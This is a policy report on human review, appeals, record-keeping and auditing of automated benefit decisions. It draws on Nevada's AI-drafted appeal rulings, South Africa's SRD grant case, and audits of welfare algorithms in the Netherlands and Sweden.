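A sudden rise in claims can have the same effect. In Nevada, weekly unemployment claims rose from the usual 20,000 to 200,000 when the pandemic closed the state's hotels and casinos, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). If the invented office's proposals rose tenfold, its 23 reviewers would have about 2 minutes for each. The software should therefore send reviewers only as many proposed terminations as they have time to review, and payments should continue in the other cases until their turn comes. Some people will be overpaid as a result, so the office should agree on this policy with whoever controls the budget before a crisis.

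### Nevada's AI-drafted appeal rulings

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) has bought a tool from Google that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals. An official called a referee holds the hearing. A language model then reads the transcript and the documents, looks up the law and drafts a ruling, which the referee approves or revises. The agency wanted help with a backlog that had exceeded 40,000 appeals.

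Accounts conflict on when Nevada DETR started using its AI tool for unemployment appeals. In May 2025 the agency's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, described the tool as already at work, and its award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), reported that it had cut the time to a decision by up to 75%. But in March 2026 The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch, then expected within weeks. The earlier results therefore probably came from trials. The agency was using the tool by September 2026, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026).

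The agency has also given very different figures for how long a review takes. Stanfield said the tool drafts a decision in two minutes and the referee spends another three to five checking it. In 2026 a spokesperson put the human review at 10 to 30 minutes. Without the tool, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours, so using the tool with a proper review could save a lot of time on a complex case and none on a simple one. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whose lawyers represent claimants, told Gizmodo in 2024 that the agency would get the savings it wanted only if the review was "very cursory" (*Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*).

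Stanfield's best argument for a short review is that the referees "participated in that hearing, so they know what they're looking for". A referee who heard the claimant explain why she quit may notice at once that the draft leaves the explanation out, which a reviewer with only the file could miss. Referees are less well placed to check the law. Unfamiliar law takes the longest to verify, which weakens Stanfield's point that the tool can find law a referee has never seen before and that the referee then only has to verify it. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to use all the documents, though the agency's director, Christopher Sewell, says that both problems are fixed.

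The contract requires a 90% success rate, meaning that state workers judge nine decisions in ten to be correct. This measures the tool's accuracy, not how often referees catch its errors. At exactly 90%, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong, and the referees' detection rate would determine whether 10 or 90 of those became rulings. The agency's award entry does not include that rate. State senator Dina Neal said in August 2026 that nobody had reviewed where the system had failed or where automation bias may have occurred. Neal wants an audit, and lawmakers plan to consider a bill on government AI in the session that begins on 1 February 2027.

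A missed error could be hard to undo. A lawyer at Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that a district court cannot replace the referee's view of the facts with its own.

Sewell said in 2024 that the agency would investigate whenever a referee disagreed with a draft. These investigations should help engineers improve the tool, but they examine only the errors that referees catch. They may also make disagreement uncomfortable. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll argues that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts knows they have become "the bottleneck" in a process built for speed. The agency could reduce this pressure by also investigating a random sample of cases in which referees agreed with the draft.

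Ordinary seeded cases would not work well here, because a referee would know she had never held the hearing. In a random tenth of appeals, the agency could instead ask referees to write down the outcome they would reach and the governing law before they open the draft. Comparing those notes with the drafts and final rulings would show how often referees abandon their own view, and a second referee could use the recording to judge whether that view or the draft was right. The wrong citations from the early tests would suit a separate exercise away from live appeals.

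### Warning signs and repairs

Between tests, an office can watch its ordinary records for signs that reviewers have stopped reviewing. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so it should lead to a check before anyone draws conclusions:

| Warning sign | What to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Review times near zero | Did the reviewer open the evidence? Did the case need only one simple check? | Hold the decisions and review them again. Release fewer proposals until reviewers have time to read them. |
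| Identical written reasons | Do the reasons fit the files? Many right terminations rest on the same rule. | Remove ready-made text for the facts. Require the figure or document behind each decision. |
| Managers penalise overrides | Do appraisals or targets count overrides? Did overrides fall after a warning? | End the penalty and give reviewers someone outside their own management to turn to. Recheck what they accepted while it applied. |
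| Reviewers almost always drop their first view for the system's | Did they find new evidence in between? | Ask for a note of what changed their minds, and test a different screen. |

As an extreme example of short reviews, Driscoll cites lawsuits against American health insurers over denied claims that doctors reportedly reviewed for an average of 1.2 seconds each.

When reviewers miss a seeded error, the office needs to know why. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, who hold that an overseer is effective only if she has the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the problem, control over her own conduct (she is not exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. The remedy depends on which of these was missing. More training will not help a reviewer who saw the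 wrong wage figure but could not correct it, or one who reached the file at the end of a ten-hour day.

Faas and colleagues mainly studied motivation. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they learned where the AI was weak and looked there, or when they concentrated on borderline grades. Some preferred answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. In a benefits office, that preference would leave the tedious wage records unread.

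Faas and colleagues drew on the workshops and on job design research to develop twelve considerations for reviewers' screens. These are meant to make the work stimulating, let people build and use skill, give them some control, connect them with colleagues and keep the demands tolerable. The invented office could show its reviewers which errors colleagues caught last month and give them a way to discuss doubtful cases. It should test any new design with seeded cases before adopting it, because participants' accounts of what they liked are not evidence that a screen helps people catch more errors.

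Reviewers cannot make most of these repairs themselves. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which others study many outputs and change the system or the way people work. A further layer enforces legal and contractual duties. In the invented office, someone other than the caseworkers has to collect the test results and notice when reviewers keep missing the same error. That person also needs the authority to correct the source of the error, redesign the screen or hire more staff.

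That person also needs patience in judging whether a repair worked. If reviewers caught 30 of 60 seeded errors before a new screen was introduced and 36 of 60 afterward, the improvement could easily be luck. To reliably detect a true rise from 50% to 60%, the office would need nearly 400 test cases before the change and as many after it. At 60 cases a month, each set would take more than six months. The office could get an answer sooner by running a larger test away from live work, with half the reviewers using the old screen and half using the new one.

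## Human review on request and appeals

Suppose the invented office's reviewers catch half of the 480 wrong terminations. The other 240 people lose their payments and may have to ask before anyone looks at their cases again. One way is to request human intervention, which is a review by a person at the claimant's request. Human involvement before a decision protects every claimant, including those who never open their post, whereas a claimant who wants human intervention has to notice the decision, understand it and make her case, perhaps with no income.

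The right to appeal is usually wider than the right to human intervention. Claimants can generally appeal against a benefit decision whether a person or a program made it, often to a tribunal outside the office. If the caseworkers were meaningfully involved, the 240 claimants would have no right to human intervention under UK data protection law, but they could still appeal.

### Rights to a review in four sets of rules

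Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires four safeguards for significant, solely automated decisions: information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. The ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), expects people to use the last three together in practice when they challenge a decision. The organisation should explain how to make a challenge when it gives the decision.

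The reviewer needs much the same authority and training as someone who reviews a decision beforehand. The ICO adds that the reviewer should have all the original facts and consider any new evidence the claimant sends. Random spot checks do not count as human intervention, because the claimant did not ask for them. The reviewer can work for the organisation that made the decision, so the right to human review is not a right to an independent tribunal.

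The organisation must act on a request without undue delay and within a month. It can take up to two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, provided it tells them why within the first month.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | What the claimant can get | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Significant and solely automated | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest | One month, or up to three |
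| EU GDPR, Article 22(3) | Significant, solely automated, and based on contract or consent | Human intervention, a chance to express a view and a way to contest | One month, or up to three |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Made with high-impact AI, even if a person was involved | "Timely" human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | No number of days |
| New Zealand's standard | Made without substantial human involvement | Review by people who can correct the decision and look beyond its automated part | None set, but the ministry must tell people any that apply |

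The European rule is less useful to benefit claimants than it looks, because benefits offices usually rely on legislation rather than contract or consent. In that case the GDPR leaves the safeguards to the law that authorises the automated decision. Its recitals say that these safeguards should include human intervention, but recitals are not binding. A claimant may therefore have to look for her rights in national law. Article 22C avoids this problem because it applies whatever the legal basis for the decision.

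Vought's memorandum for American agencies covers the most decisions but does not define "when appropriate". Agencies may extend an existing appeals process and should avoid unnecessarily burdening the people who use it. The memorandum gives the public no enforceable rights, so a federal claimant insisting on an appeal would have to rely on other law, such as the statute governing her benefit.

The standard in the New Zealand Gazette gives the clearest description of the reviewer's powers. Suppose a program stops a payment because a claimant's income exceeded the limit in March. The figure is correct, but her employer had paid three months' overdue wages at once. A reviewer who may check only the program's work would confirm the decision. Under the New Zealand standard, the reviewer could ask what the money was for. The British draft leads to a similar result if the claimant knows to send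 the evidence. The ministry must also keep the channel for appeals separate from its contact point for general inquiries and complaints about automation.

### Whether payments continue during an appeal

Unlike these four rules, American constitutional law requires an office to keep paying some benefits while it reviews a decision to stop them. New York used to offer welfare recipients a full hearing only after it stopped their payments. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a hearing must come first, because an eligible person could otherwise have nothing to live on while waiting. The recipient must receive notice with reasons, and can appear in person, present evidence and question adverse witnesses before an impartial official.

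The Court soon limited this protection. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because eligibility did not depend on financial need. Courts now weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. *Goldberg* also concerned ongoing payments. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation as Due Process* that this mattered in the federal lawsuit over Michigan's MiDAS system. The four remaining claimants had already received their benefits, and the state took money back months or years after sending notices. The appeals court distinguished their case from earlier due process rulings, and that distinction helped two agency supervisors obtain immunity.

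Continuing payments during appeals costs money, because some people whose payments should stop will also appeal. In the invented office, suppose reviewers wrongly reject 75 correct terminations and approve the other 7,445, along with the 240 wrong ones. If 5% of the 7,445 appeal, paying about 372 people $200 a week for four weeks would cost about $298,000. If 10% of the 240 appeal, the same policy would keep 24 people from going four weeks without income.

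The office could try to recover the $298,000, though many of these people could not easily repay it. It could also decide appeals within a week, which would cut the sum to about $74,000. If payments stop before the appeal is decided, a delay costs the office little, even though the claimant loses a great deal. Continuing to pay gives managers a financial reason to hear appeals promptly.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

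South Africa's government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. It pays R370 a month (about US$23) to adults aged 18 to 59 who have insufficient means. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and the South African Social Security Agency used automated checks to decide who qualified.

Judge Twala (2025) described two such checks in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. One searched government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, for signs that the applicant had other support. The other added up the deposits in the applicant's bank account and excluded anyone who had received more than R624 that month. The bank check counted deposits regardless of their purpose, so it could treat a loan, or money held for a relative, as income. When the two checks gave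 different results, the bank check's result prevailed.

Applicants had 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal appointed by the minister. But the regulations barred them from submitting any evidence they had not provided with the application, and the application form had no place for extra documents. Suppose a woman's sister lent her R700 for medicine. She would fail the bank check and be refused the grant. On appeal, the tribunal would see the same R700, because she could not submit a letter from her sister showing that the money was a loan.

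In July 2023 the Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the system in court. The government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow and should become a full rehearing with new evidence. It argued that this wider process would also fix other faults, including wrongful exclusions and conflicts between the checks. Twala was not persuaded, because people with almost no money would still wait too long between application and appeal.

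Twala accepted that a programme of this size needs safeguards against fraud, and rejected the applicants' objection to two questions on the form about how they supported themselves. But both sides agreed that the databases were unreliable, and the judge called it "absurd" to expect applicants to update the government's records. Applicants also gave evidence, which the state did not contradict, that the agency refused people whose names appeared in a database without checking why they were listed. The agency itself had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its reports. Twala concluded that the government kept using both checks to reduce the number of recipients, and that this was unreasonable and unconstitutional.

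The order of 23 January 2025 struck down the provisions for both checks. It limited "income" to regular money from work, business or investments, and "financial support" to regular money that the person has a legal right to receive. It let people apply at the agency's offices. It also deleted the word "not" from one regulation so that applicants could submit new evidence on appeal. The government had to produce plans to raise the grant and the income threshold, and to fix late payments, since 10% to 15% of successful applicants went unpaid each month.

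Twala gave the government leave to appeal against the whole judgment in March 2025. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, 2026). The IEJ complains in *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) that the government has appealed instead of carrying out the order, and that the Treasury has pressed the agency to extend similar checks to grants for children, older people and people with disabilities.

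It is hard to measure how many people the automated checks excluded. The number of recipients fell to 5.6 million in 2022, and Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall to the new digital process. But the April 2022 rules also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350, so the process cannot account for the whole fall. The applicants cited a 2021 report which estimated that about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people were wrongly rejected. That estimate relied on conversations with officials about outdated unemployment data, and it predates the 2022 rules.

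At the August hearing, the state again relied on appeals. Its counsel acknowledged that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the records corrected. The state argued that replacing the automated process with a human one would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons (2026), in *South Africa*). The applicants' counsel, Jason Brickhill, replied that people lodge a million appeals a month and that 99% fail, which "ought to be a massive red flag" (Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*).

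According to the state's counsel, the tribunal checks applicants' circumstances against information from the databases. Unless someone has corrected the record, the tribunal is likely to repeat any original mistake, which is a good reason to distrust the high refusal rate. The rate alone does not prove that the system is wrong, because many appeals may be weak. The agency also checks eligibility every month, so the same people may appeal repeatedly.

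The argument that human review would cause paralysis is stronger for applications than for appeals. Spending 10 minutes every month on each of the 15 million people on the system would require about 20,800 reviewers, each with 120 hours a month for casework. Reviewing a million appeals a month at the same pace would require about 1,400. That is still a large number, but better income checks would reduce it by preventing some appeals.

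A right to human contact does little for people if an agency has too few staff to provide it. Ho and colleagues describe a lawsuit in Missouri, where the food assistance agency denied people benefits for missing a required interview, though it was so short of staff that applicants found it practically impossible to arrange one. The court ordered monitoring of how well the agency offered interviews and answered calls.

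### Whether appeals keep a system accurate

Appeals may correct few of an automated system's mistakes, although governments often cite the right to appeal when defending such systems. In the invented office, if 10% of the 240 people whose payments were wrongly stopped appeal and 80% of them win, the office corrects 19 decisions and leaves 221 wrong. Even if everyone who appealed won, it would correct only 24. If reviewers caught 60% of wrong terminations rather than 50%, they would prevent 48 more people from losing their payments.

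Appeals did even less in Michigan, where the state later reversed some 44,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

People who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. Someone with a lawyer, a reliable internet connection or a large sum at stake is probably more likely to get through the process. Wits University notes that South Africa's applications and appeals were both online only, which shut some of the same people out of both.

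The success rate of appeals is therefore a poor measure of the system's accuracy. In the invented office, 24 of the people who appeal have lost their payments wrongly, and 19 of them win. If 372 people whose terminations were correct also appeal and lose, the success rate is about 5%. If only 50 of them do, it is about 26%, even though the system has made the same errors.

A successful appeal may also leave the cause of the error in place. A tribunal can restore one person's payment, but the same misread wage file may cause another batch of wrong terminations the next month. In a related criticism, Ho and colleagues say the courts in the Michigan litigation focused more on the wording of notices than on how the agency had designed and supervised its fraud detection.

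### Sampling decisions as well as hearing appeals

Ho and colleagues conclude that appeals probably do little to improve accuracy across a whole system, and that agencies should test and monitor their systems directly. They argue that the balancing test in *Mathews* requires this testing and monitoring, since nobody can weigh the risk of a wrong decision without measuring it. They draw on the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued in 1974 for quality control inside agencies. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues suggest that staff regularly check a random sample of a system's outputs, with more scrutiny for systems that act more independently.

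A sample includes people who would never appeal. In a sample of 200, the office would expect to find about six errors. That is fewer than the 19 it corrects on appeal, but from those six it could estimate that about 230 of the 7,685 terminations its reviewers let through are wrong, with a wide range of roughly 110 to 490. It cannot make such an estimate from the 19 successful appeals, because it does not know how many other people had a good case but did not appeal.

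Sampling also allows a fair comparison with human decisions, which can be poor too. In 2023, nearly half of US food assistance denials were improper or lacked adequate notice, according to Ho and colleagues.

Supporters of a right to contest AI decisions argue that it makes large systems fairer as well as more accurate. Mashaw also thought that courts paid too much attention to accuracy and neglected other purposes of due process, such as dignity, transparency and social trust. A quality checker can correct a claimant's file without speaking to her, but in an appeal she can say what happened and require someone to answer. She may also know something that no record contains, such as why her sister sent her R700. Checking a sample of 200 leaves 7,485 terminations unchecked, so it cannot replace each person's right to challenge their own.

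Better sampling is therefore a poor reason to restrict appeals, but an office can learn much more from the appeals it already hears. The ICO advises organisations to analyse the results of human reviews. If one misread wage file caused half of the 240 errors, about 10 of the 19 successful appeals would involve that file. Staff who noticed this could find the other 110 people affected and restore their payments without waiting for them to appeal.

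## Keeping records and auditing the system

Staff could find the other 110 people affected by the misread wage file only if the office had recorded which file it used for each decision. The office needs such records to explain a single termination, and an auditor needs them to examine thousands of terminations together.

### The record of one decision

Suppose a claimant asks in November why the invented office stopped her payments in April. By then her employer may have corrected its wage file, the office may have changed its rules, and the reviewer may have left. The office can reconstruct the decision only from what it stored at the time:

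| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Input data and source | March earnings of $1,900, copied from the employer's file of 4 April | The employer may later correct the file. |
| Time of each step | Proposal on 5 April, review on 9 April, payment stopped on 10 April | The order shows whether the review came first. |
| System and rule version | Model 3.2, income rules of 1 January | Another version may give another answer. |
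| Output | Score of 0.83, proposal to terminate | The reviewer may have decided differently. |
| Threshold | 0.80 | Managers may have moved it since. |
| What the reviewer saw | A copy of each screen, in order | She could not weigh a payslip that the screen left out. |
| What she did | Opened the wage file but no payslips, then confirmed | An auditor can tell whether she checked the evidence. |
| What she wrote | "March earnings exceed the limit" | The claimant needs a fact and a rule to dispute. |
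| Notice sent | The letter itself, with the address and date | The letter may give different grounds from the file. |

The office should store a copy of each input rather than a link to the database, where the data may later change. It should also label each step in words an outsider can understand, and state whether a person or a program took it. Even an agency employee could not understand the label "batch" in Michigan's MiDAS logs.

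An auditor can find missing records by counting. If the payment system stopped 7,685 payments last month, there should be 7,685 complete records. To detect tampering, the software can compute a hash of each day's records and send it to someone outside the department. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The office also needs basic records of the claims that the system took no action on. Without them, an auditor cannot tell how many people in each group were unaffected.

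### What the law and the draft standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, does not include explaining a decision to the person affected among the purposes of the logs. It lists three purposes: identifying risks and substantial changes, helping the provider monitor the system after it reaches the market, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

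The article sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. No such list applies to benefits systems, so a provider could log only errors and version changes and argue that it had complied, even if nobody could recover the wage figure behind a termination of benefits.

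Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*).

Six months is too short for benefits records. If Michigan had deleted its logs after six months, the record of a fraud finding from October 2013 would have disappeared in April 2014, a year before claimants first sued and about three years before the state finished its review. A benefits office should keep each record for as long as someone can appeal the decision or the office can reclaim the money. Storage is cheap. At 2 megabytes a case, seven years of the invented office's 8,000 monthly proposals would take about 1.3 terabytes and fit on one ordinary disk. The greater risk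 is to privacy, because the records contain years of wages, letters and perhaps medical notes. The office should limit who can open them, log each time someone does, and delete them when the period ends.

The British draft advice comes closer to what a claimant needs. For significant, solely automated decisions, the ICO says that organisations should use a system that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points, or of the factors considered at each. If the system compared alternatives, the organisation should understand why the system did not choose them. In the invented office, the decision points might be whether the wage file belonged to the right person, whether her income exceeded the limit, whether an exception applied and whether the score passed the threshold. The ICO says organisations "should" do this, which is weaker than the "must" it uses for explaining the decision.

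Technical standards will fill in some of the detail for the AI Act. A provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the Act's matching requirements. The first such standard for high-risk AI covers quality management, and the Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The two logging standards are further behind. Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the international one had reached its final draft and the European one had only just gone out for comment. The European standard is due to be published on 30 May 2027, which would leave providers about six months before the logging duty starts for new benefits systems in December 2027.

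The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes a log entry as combining parts such as a time, a source, a type of event, the data itself and a level of severity. A user overriding the system counts as a type of event. Providers choose which events to log according to risk. According to the draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, so an office should expect to add fields after launch. Judging by the summary in *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, most of the required information concerns errors and how the system handled them, so an office would also have to ask for the legal rule, the reviewer's reasons and the notice itself.

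The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability for Article 12. The logs must record enough about how the system was working for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. MiDAS might have passed that test while it averaged people's wages, because it was working as its makers designed it to.

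Two other parts of the CEN draft would help a benefits office more. The first is that an event can include an expected change that fails to happen, such as an employer's monthly file not arriving. The second is that if a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must set a retention period long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. An eviction after a wrongly stopped payment would seem to be such a harm, which is a good argument for keeping logs well beyond six months.

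### Records of generated text

When a language model summarises a file or recommends an outcome, the office has more to store:

- the full prompt, including standing instructions that staff never see;
- the text of every document that the software retrieved for the model;
- the settings, such as how much randomness the model may use;
- the exact model version, since a supplier can change the model behind a product name.

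The record should also hold the model's original text alongside the version that the reviewer edited.

Even with all of this, a second run may produce a different answer. Setting the randomness to zero reduces the variation but may not remove it, because tiny rounding differences in the supplier's computers can change which word the model produces next. Landau and colleagues define reproducibility strictly, requiring the same inputs to produce the same outputs at the time of the challenge. They add that some AI techniques may be incompatible with contesting a decision and that agencies should not use them in some contexts. Taken literally, this would rule out many language models for deciding benefit claims.

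Like a model, a caseworker might decide the same file differently on another day, and the law tolerates this if she gives proper reasons. But a tribunal can question her about those reasons, while a model asked to explain an old answer simply generates new text. A sensible compromise is to have a person or fixed rules make the decision and let the model draft the letter. The office can then reconstruct the decision exactly, even if it cannot regenerate the letter word for word.

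If a model recommends outcomes, staff should run a sample of files through it several times and compare the recommendation, the facts and the rule cited, ignoring differences in wording. A few runs may not be enough, because if one run in ten gives a different recommendation for a file, five runs will still all agree about 59% of the time. If the recommendation for a file changes between runs, a caseworker should decide the case without the model. Agreement between runs does not mean the recommendation is right, since a model can misread the same payslip every time.

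Suppliers also retire old versions, and nobody can then rerun the cases that depended on them. An office that runs an openly available model on its own servers can keep a copy. Other offices should use the notice period to run several hundred past cases through both the old version and its replacement, store the results and have caseworkers study the differences. The new version should pass the same tests as the old one before it handles real claims.

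### Replaying 500 cases

The invented office checks its records by rerunning 500 of the past year's proposed terminations, chosen at random. Staff load each case's recorded inputs, rules and model version into a test copy of the system that cannot send letters or stop payments. They compare the scores as well as the proposals, because a score could fall from 0.90 to 0.81 without changing the proposal. The output matches the original in 488 cases and differs in 12, or 2.4%.

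Staff then trace each difference by restoring one element at a time (the original wage file, the old rule, the earlier software) until the original output returns:

| Cases | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The record held only a link to the wage file, which the employer later corrected. | Store a copy of the data. |
| 3 | Someone changed a rule without giving it a new version number. | Number and date every change. |
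| 2 | A software update changed the rounding, so a score of 0.800 became 0.799 and fell below the threshold. | Record the version of the supporting software too. |
| 1 | An employee changed the output by hand, and the log did not show it. | Log manual changes. |
| 1 | Staff find no cause. | Report it to the provider as a fault. |

Besides making the technical repair, the office should reopen any of the five cases with corrected wages in which the system no longer proposes termination once it has the right figure. Those claimants may have lost their payments wrongly. The office should then search for everyone else whose employer sent a correction.

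The sample also leaves some uncertainty. Twelve differences in 500 are consistent with a true rate of about 1.4% to 4.1%, by the Wilson method used earlier for seeded cases. That is roughly 1,300 to 4,000 of the year's 96,000 proposals.

A replay that finds no differences still leaves some uncertainty. Suppose the office makes its repairs, then replays 300 new cases and finds no differences. If the true rate of differences were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The office therefore cannot rule out a rate of about 1%, or 80 of its 8,000 proposals each month. When a test finds no differences, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit on the rate, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a difference.

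Replaying decisions tests whether the record is complete and the system is consistent, but not whether the decisions were right. For example, a faithful copy of MiDAS would reach the same false findings every time.

### Contracts that let auditors in

A supplier that hosts the system may hold most of the logs, and the AI Act requires each side to keep only those under its own control. An office therefore needs to secure its access before it signs the contract. Vought advises US federal agencies to keep sufficient rights to government data, consider terms that prevent dependence on one vendor, and monitor the product after the award. The invented office could turn that advice into specific duties for its supplier:

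- Each day, send the office a full copy of every decision record in a format that other software can read.
- Give the office and its auditors access to the model, the rules and past test results, and keep every past version in working order for as long as the office keeps its records.
- Give 60 days' notice of any change to the model, rules or data sources, and report urgent security fixes within a day.
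- Answer auditors' questions at no extra charge.
- Never use the office's test cases to train or adjust the system.

The last duty follows from Vought's concern that a developer who trains a system on the test data can make it look accurate in the test even if it performs worse on real claims.

If a federal agency cannot see a high-impact system's source code, model or data, Vought requires it to run the pre-deployment tests another way. For example, the agency can query the service and observe its outputs, or give the vendor evaluation data and obtain the results.

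Staff can learn a lot by querying the system. They could submit records for two invented claimants who differ only in age and see whether the scores change. But a system with 30 yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion possible combinations, so even if staff find problems this way, they can never show that there are none. Queries to the model will also miss errors made before the data reach it, such as a separate program misreading the wage file. Sending data to the vendor has a further weakness, because the vendor sees the test and runs it. These methods are a reasonable minimum for a product the agency has already bought, but they don't justify signing a contract without access.

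### Trade secrets and fraud prevention

Suppliers often call their models trade secrets, and agencies say that fraudsters would exploit any details they learned. Both arguments have some force against publishing everything. A competitor could copy a published model, and a claimant who knew that the system ignored earnings below a certain sum could report earnings just under it.

They are much weaker against an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement and examines the model on the office's premises. According to VDE, the draft ISO/IEC standard similarly allows third parties to access logs if they have permission and can keep the logs secure and confidential and delete them when they no longer need them.

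The risk of helping fraudsters justifies less secrecy than agencies tend to claim, even toward the general public. People can't change their age to avoid a check, so publishing how often an agency wrongly selects people in each age group gives fraudsters little help. The exact thresholds and combinations of warning signs are more sensitive, and an agency could reasonably show those only to auditors and courts.

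### Who audits, and what they test

ISO/IEC distinguish between audits by the organisation itself, by an interested party such as a customer, and by an independent body. The invented office could use all three. Its own audit unit can replay cases every month, but it reports to managers it may need to criticise. As a customer, the office can inspect its supplier. A national audit office is more independent, but it may arrive years after the harm and depends on the records that the invented office kept.

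Landau and colleagues list several ways in which a decision can go wrong. An auditor can test for each:

| Source of error | Test |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate, biased or irrelevant training data | Compare a sample of the past outcomes used in training with the original evidence. |
| Rules that misstate the law | Have a benefits lawyer decide invented cases by hand and compare the results. |
| Wrong or incomplete data about the claimant | Check stored wages against payslips. |
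| A reviewer who misreads the output | Use seeded test cases. |
| Errors that remain even when everything works as intended | Estimate the error rate from a random sample, for each group of claimants. |

The comparison between groups can give contradictory answers. Suppose an auditor divides the invented office's claimants by the language they speak at home:

| | Official language | Another language |
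|---|---|---|
| People entitled to their payments | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| Proposed terminations | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong proposals | 300 | 180 |
| Share of proposals that are wrong | 6% | 6% |
| Share of entitled people who face a wrong proposal | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The proposals are equally reliable for both groups, but an entitled person who speaks another language is almost five times as likely to face a wrong one. In 2016, researchers proved that this conflict is often unavoidable. If one group contains a larger share of ineligible people, an imperfect system cannot match all three error rates across the groups: the share of proposals that are wrong, the share of entitled people wrongly selected, and the share of ineligible people missed.

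The office therefore has to choose which rate matters most. For terminations, it should probably be the share of entitled people who face a wrong proposal, since that is the risk to someone who has done nothing wrong. If the gap is large, the auditor should look for a cause. In this example, letters that the claimants could not read might explain some of the gap.

All these rates depend on knowing who was entitled, and past investigations are a poor guide to that. An office that checks immigrants twice as often as other people will find more of their errors, even if both groups make errors equally often. A model trained on those results may select even more immigrants for checks. A random sample avoids this problem because the office checks everyone in it, whatever the system proposed.

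### Audits in the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain

In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published an examination of nine government algorithms. It assessed each against a framework covering governance, the model and its data, privacy and IT controls. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. The police had not checked their crime prediction system for bias. The national office for identity data could not check for itself whether a supplier's software judged passport photographs correctly. Access terms in a contract should prevent this kind of problem.

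These findings are more than four years old, and the systems may have changed. In 2024 the same auditors surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used, and only 5% of the 433 appeared in the national public register. Many of the systems were experiments or internal tools, which makes the low share less alarming.

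From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients a year and help choose whom to investigate. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with Wired and Dutch outlets, obtained the model and its training data, which covered 12,707 earlier investigations. The reporters varied the characteristics of invented claimants to see how the scores changed. In March 2023 they reported that being a woman, having children or struggling with Dutch could raise a person's score.

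Rotterdam had already stopped using the model after criticism from its own audit office, and said it could not guarantee a system free of bias. The city deserves credit for giving the reporters the model. Because the training data came from past investigations, the reporters' analysis is better evidence of what raised a score than of how often scores were wrong. Amsterdam tested its own model for bias and later abandoned it.

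Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused to release its model, which selected parents for checks on the benefit they receive while caring for a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet instead used data on about 6,000 people the agency investigated in 2017. The agency had picked about 1,000 of them at random, and the model had picked the rest. The random group let the reporters estimate how common errors were among all applicants and compare that with the model's choices.

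Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet reported in November 2024 that the model Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used to select people for benefit fraud investigations disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without degrees, and was more likely to select them wrongly. The agency replied that the system complied with Swedish law and that human investigators made the decisions. The data were seven years old, so they could not show how the model worked in 2024. The agency could have settled that question by giving an independent auditor access to the model.

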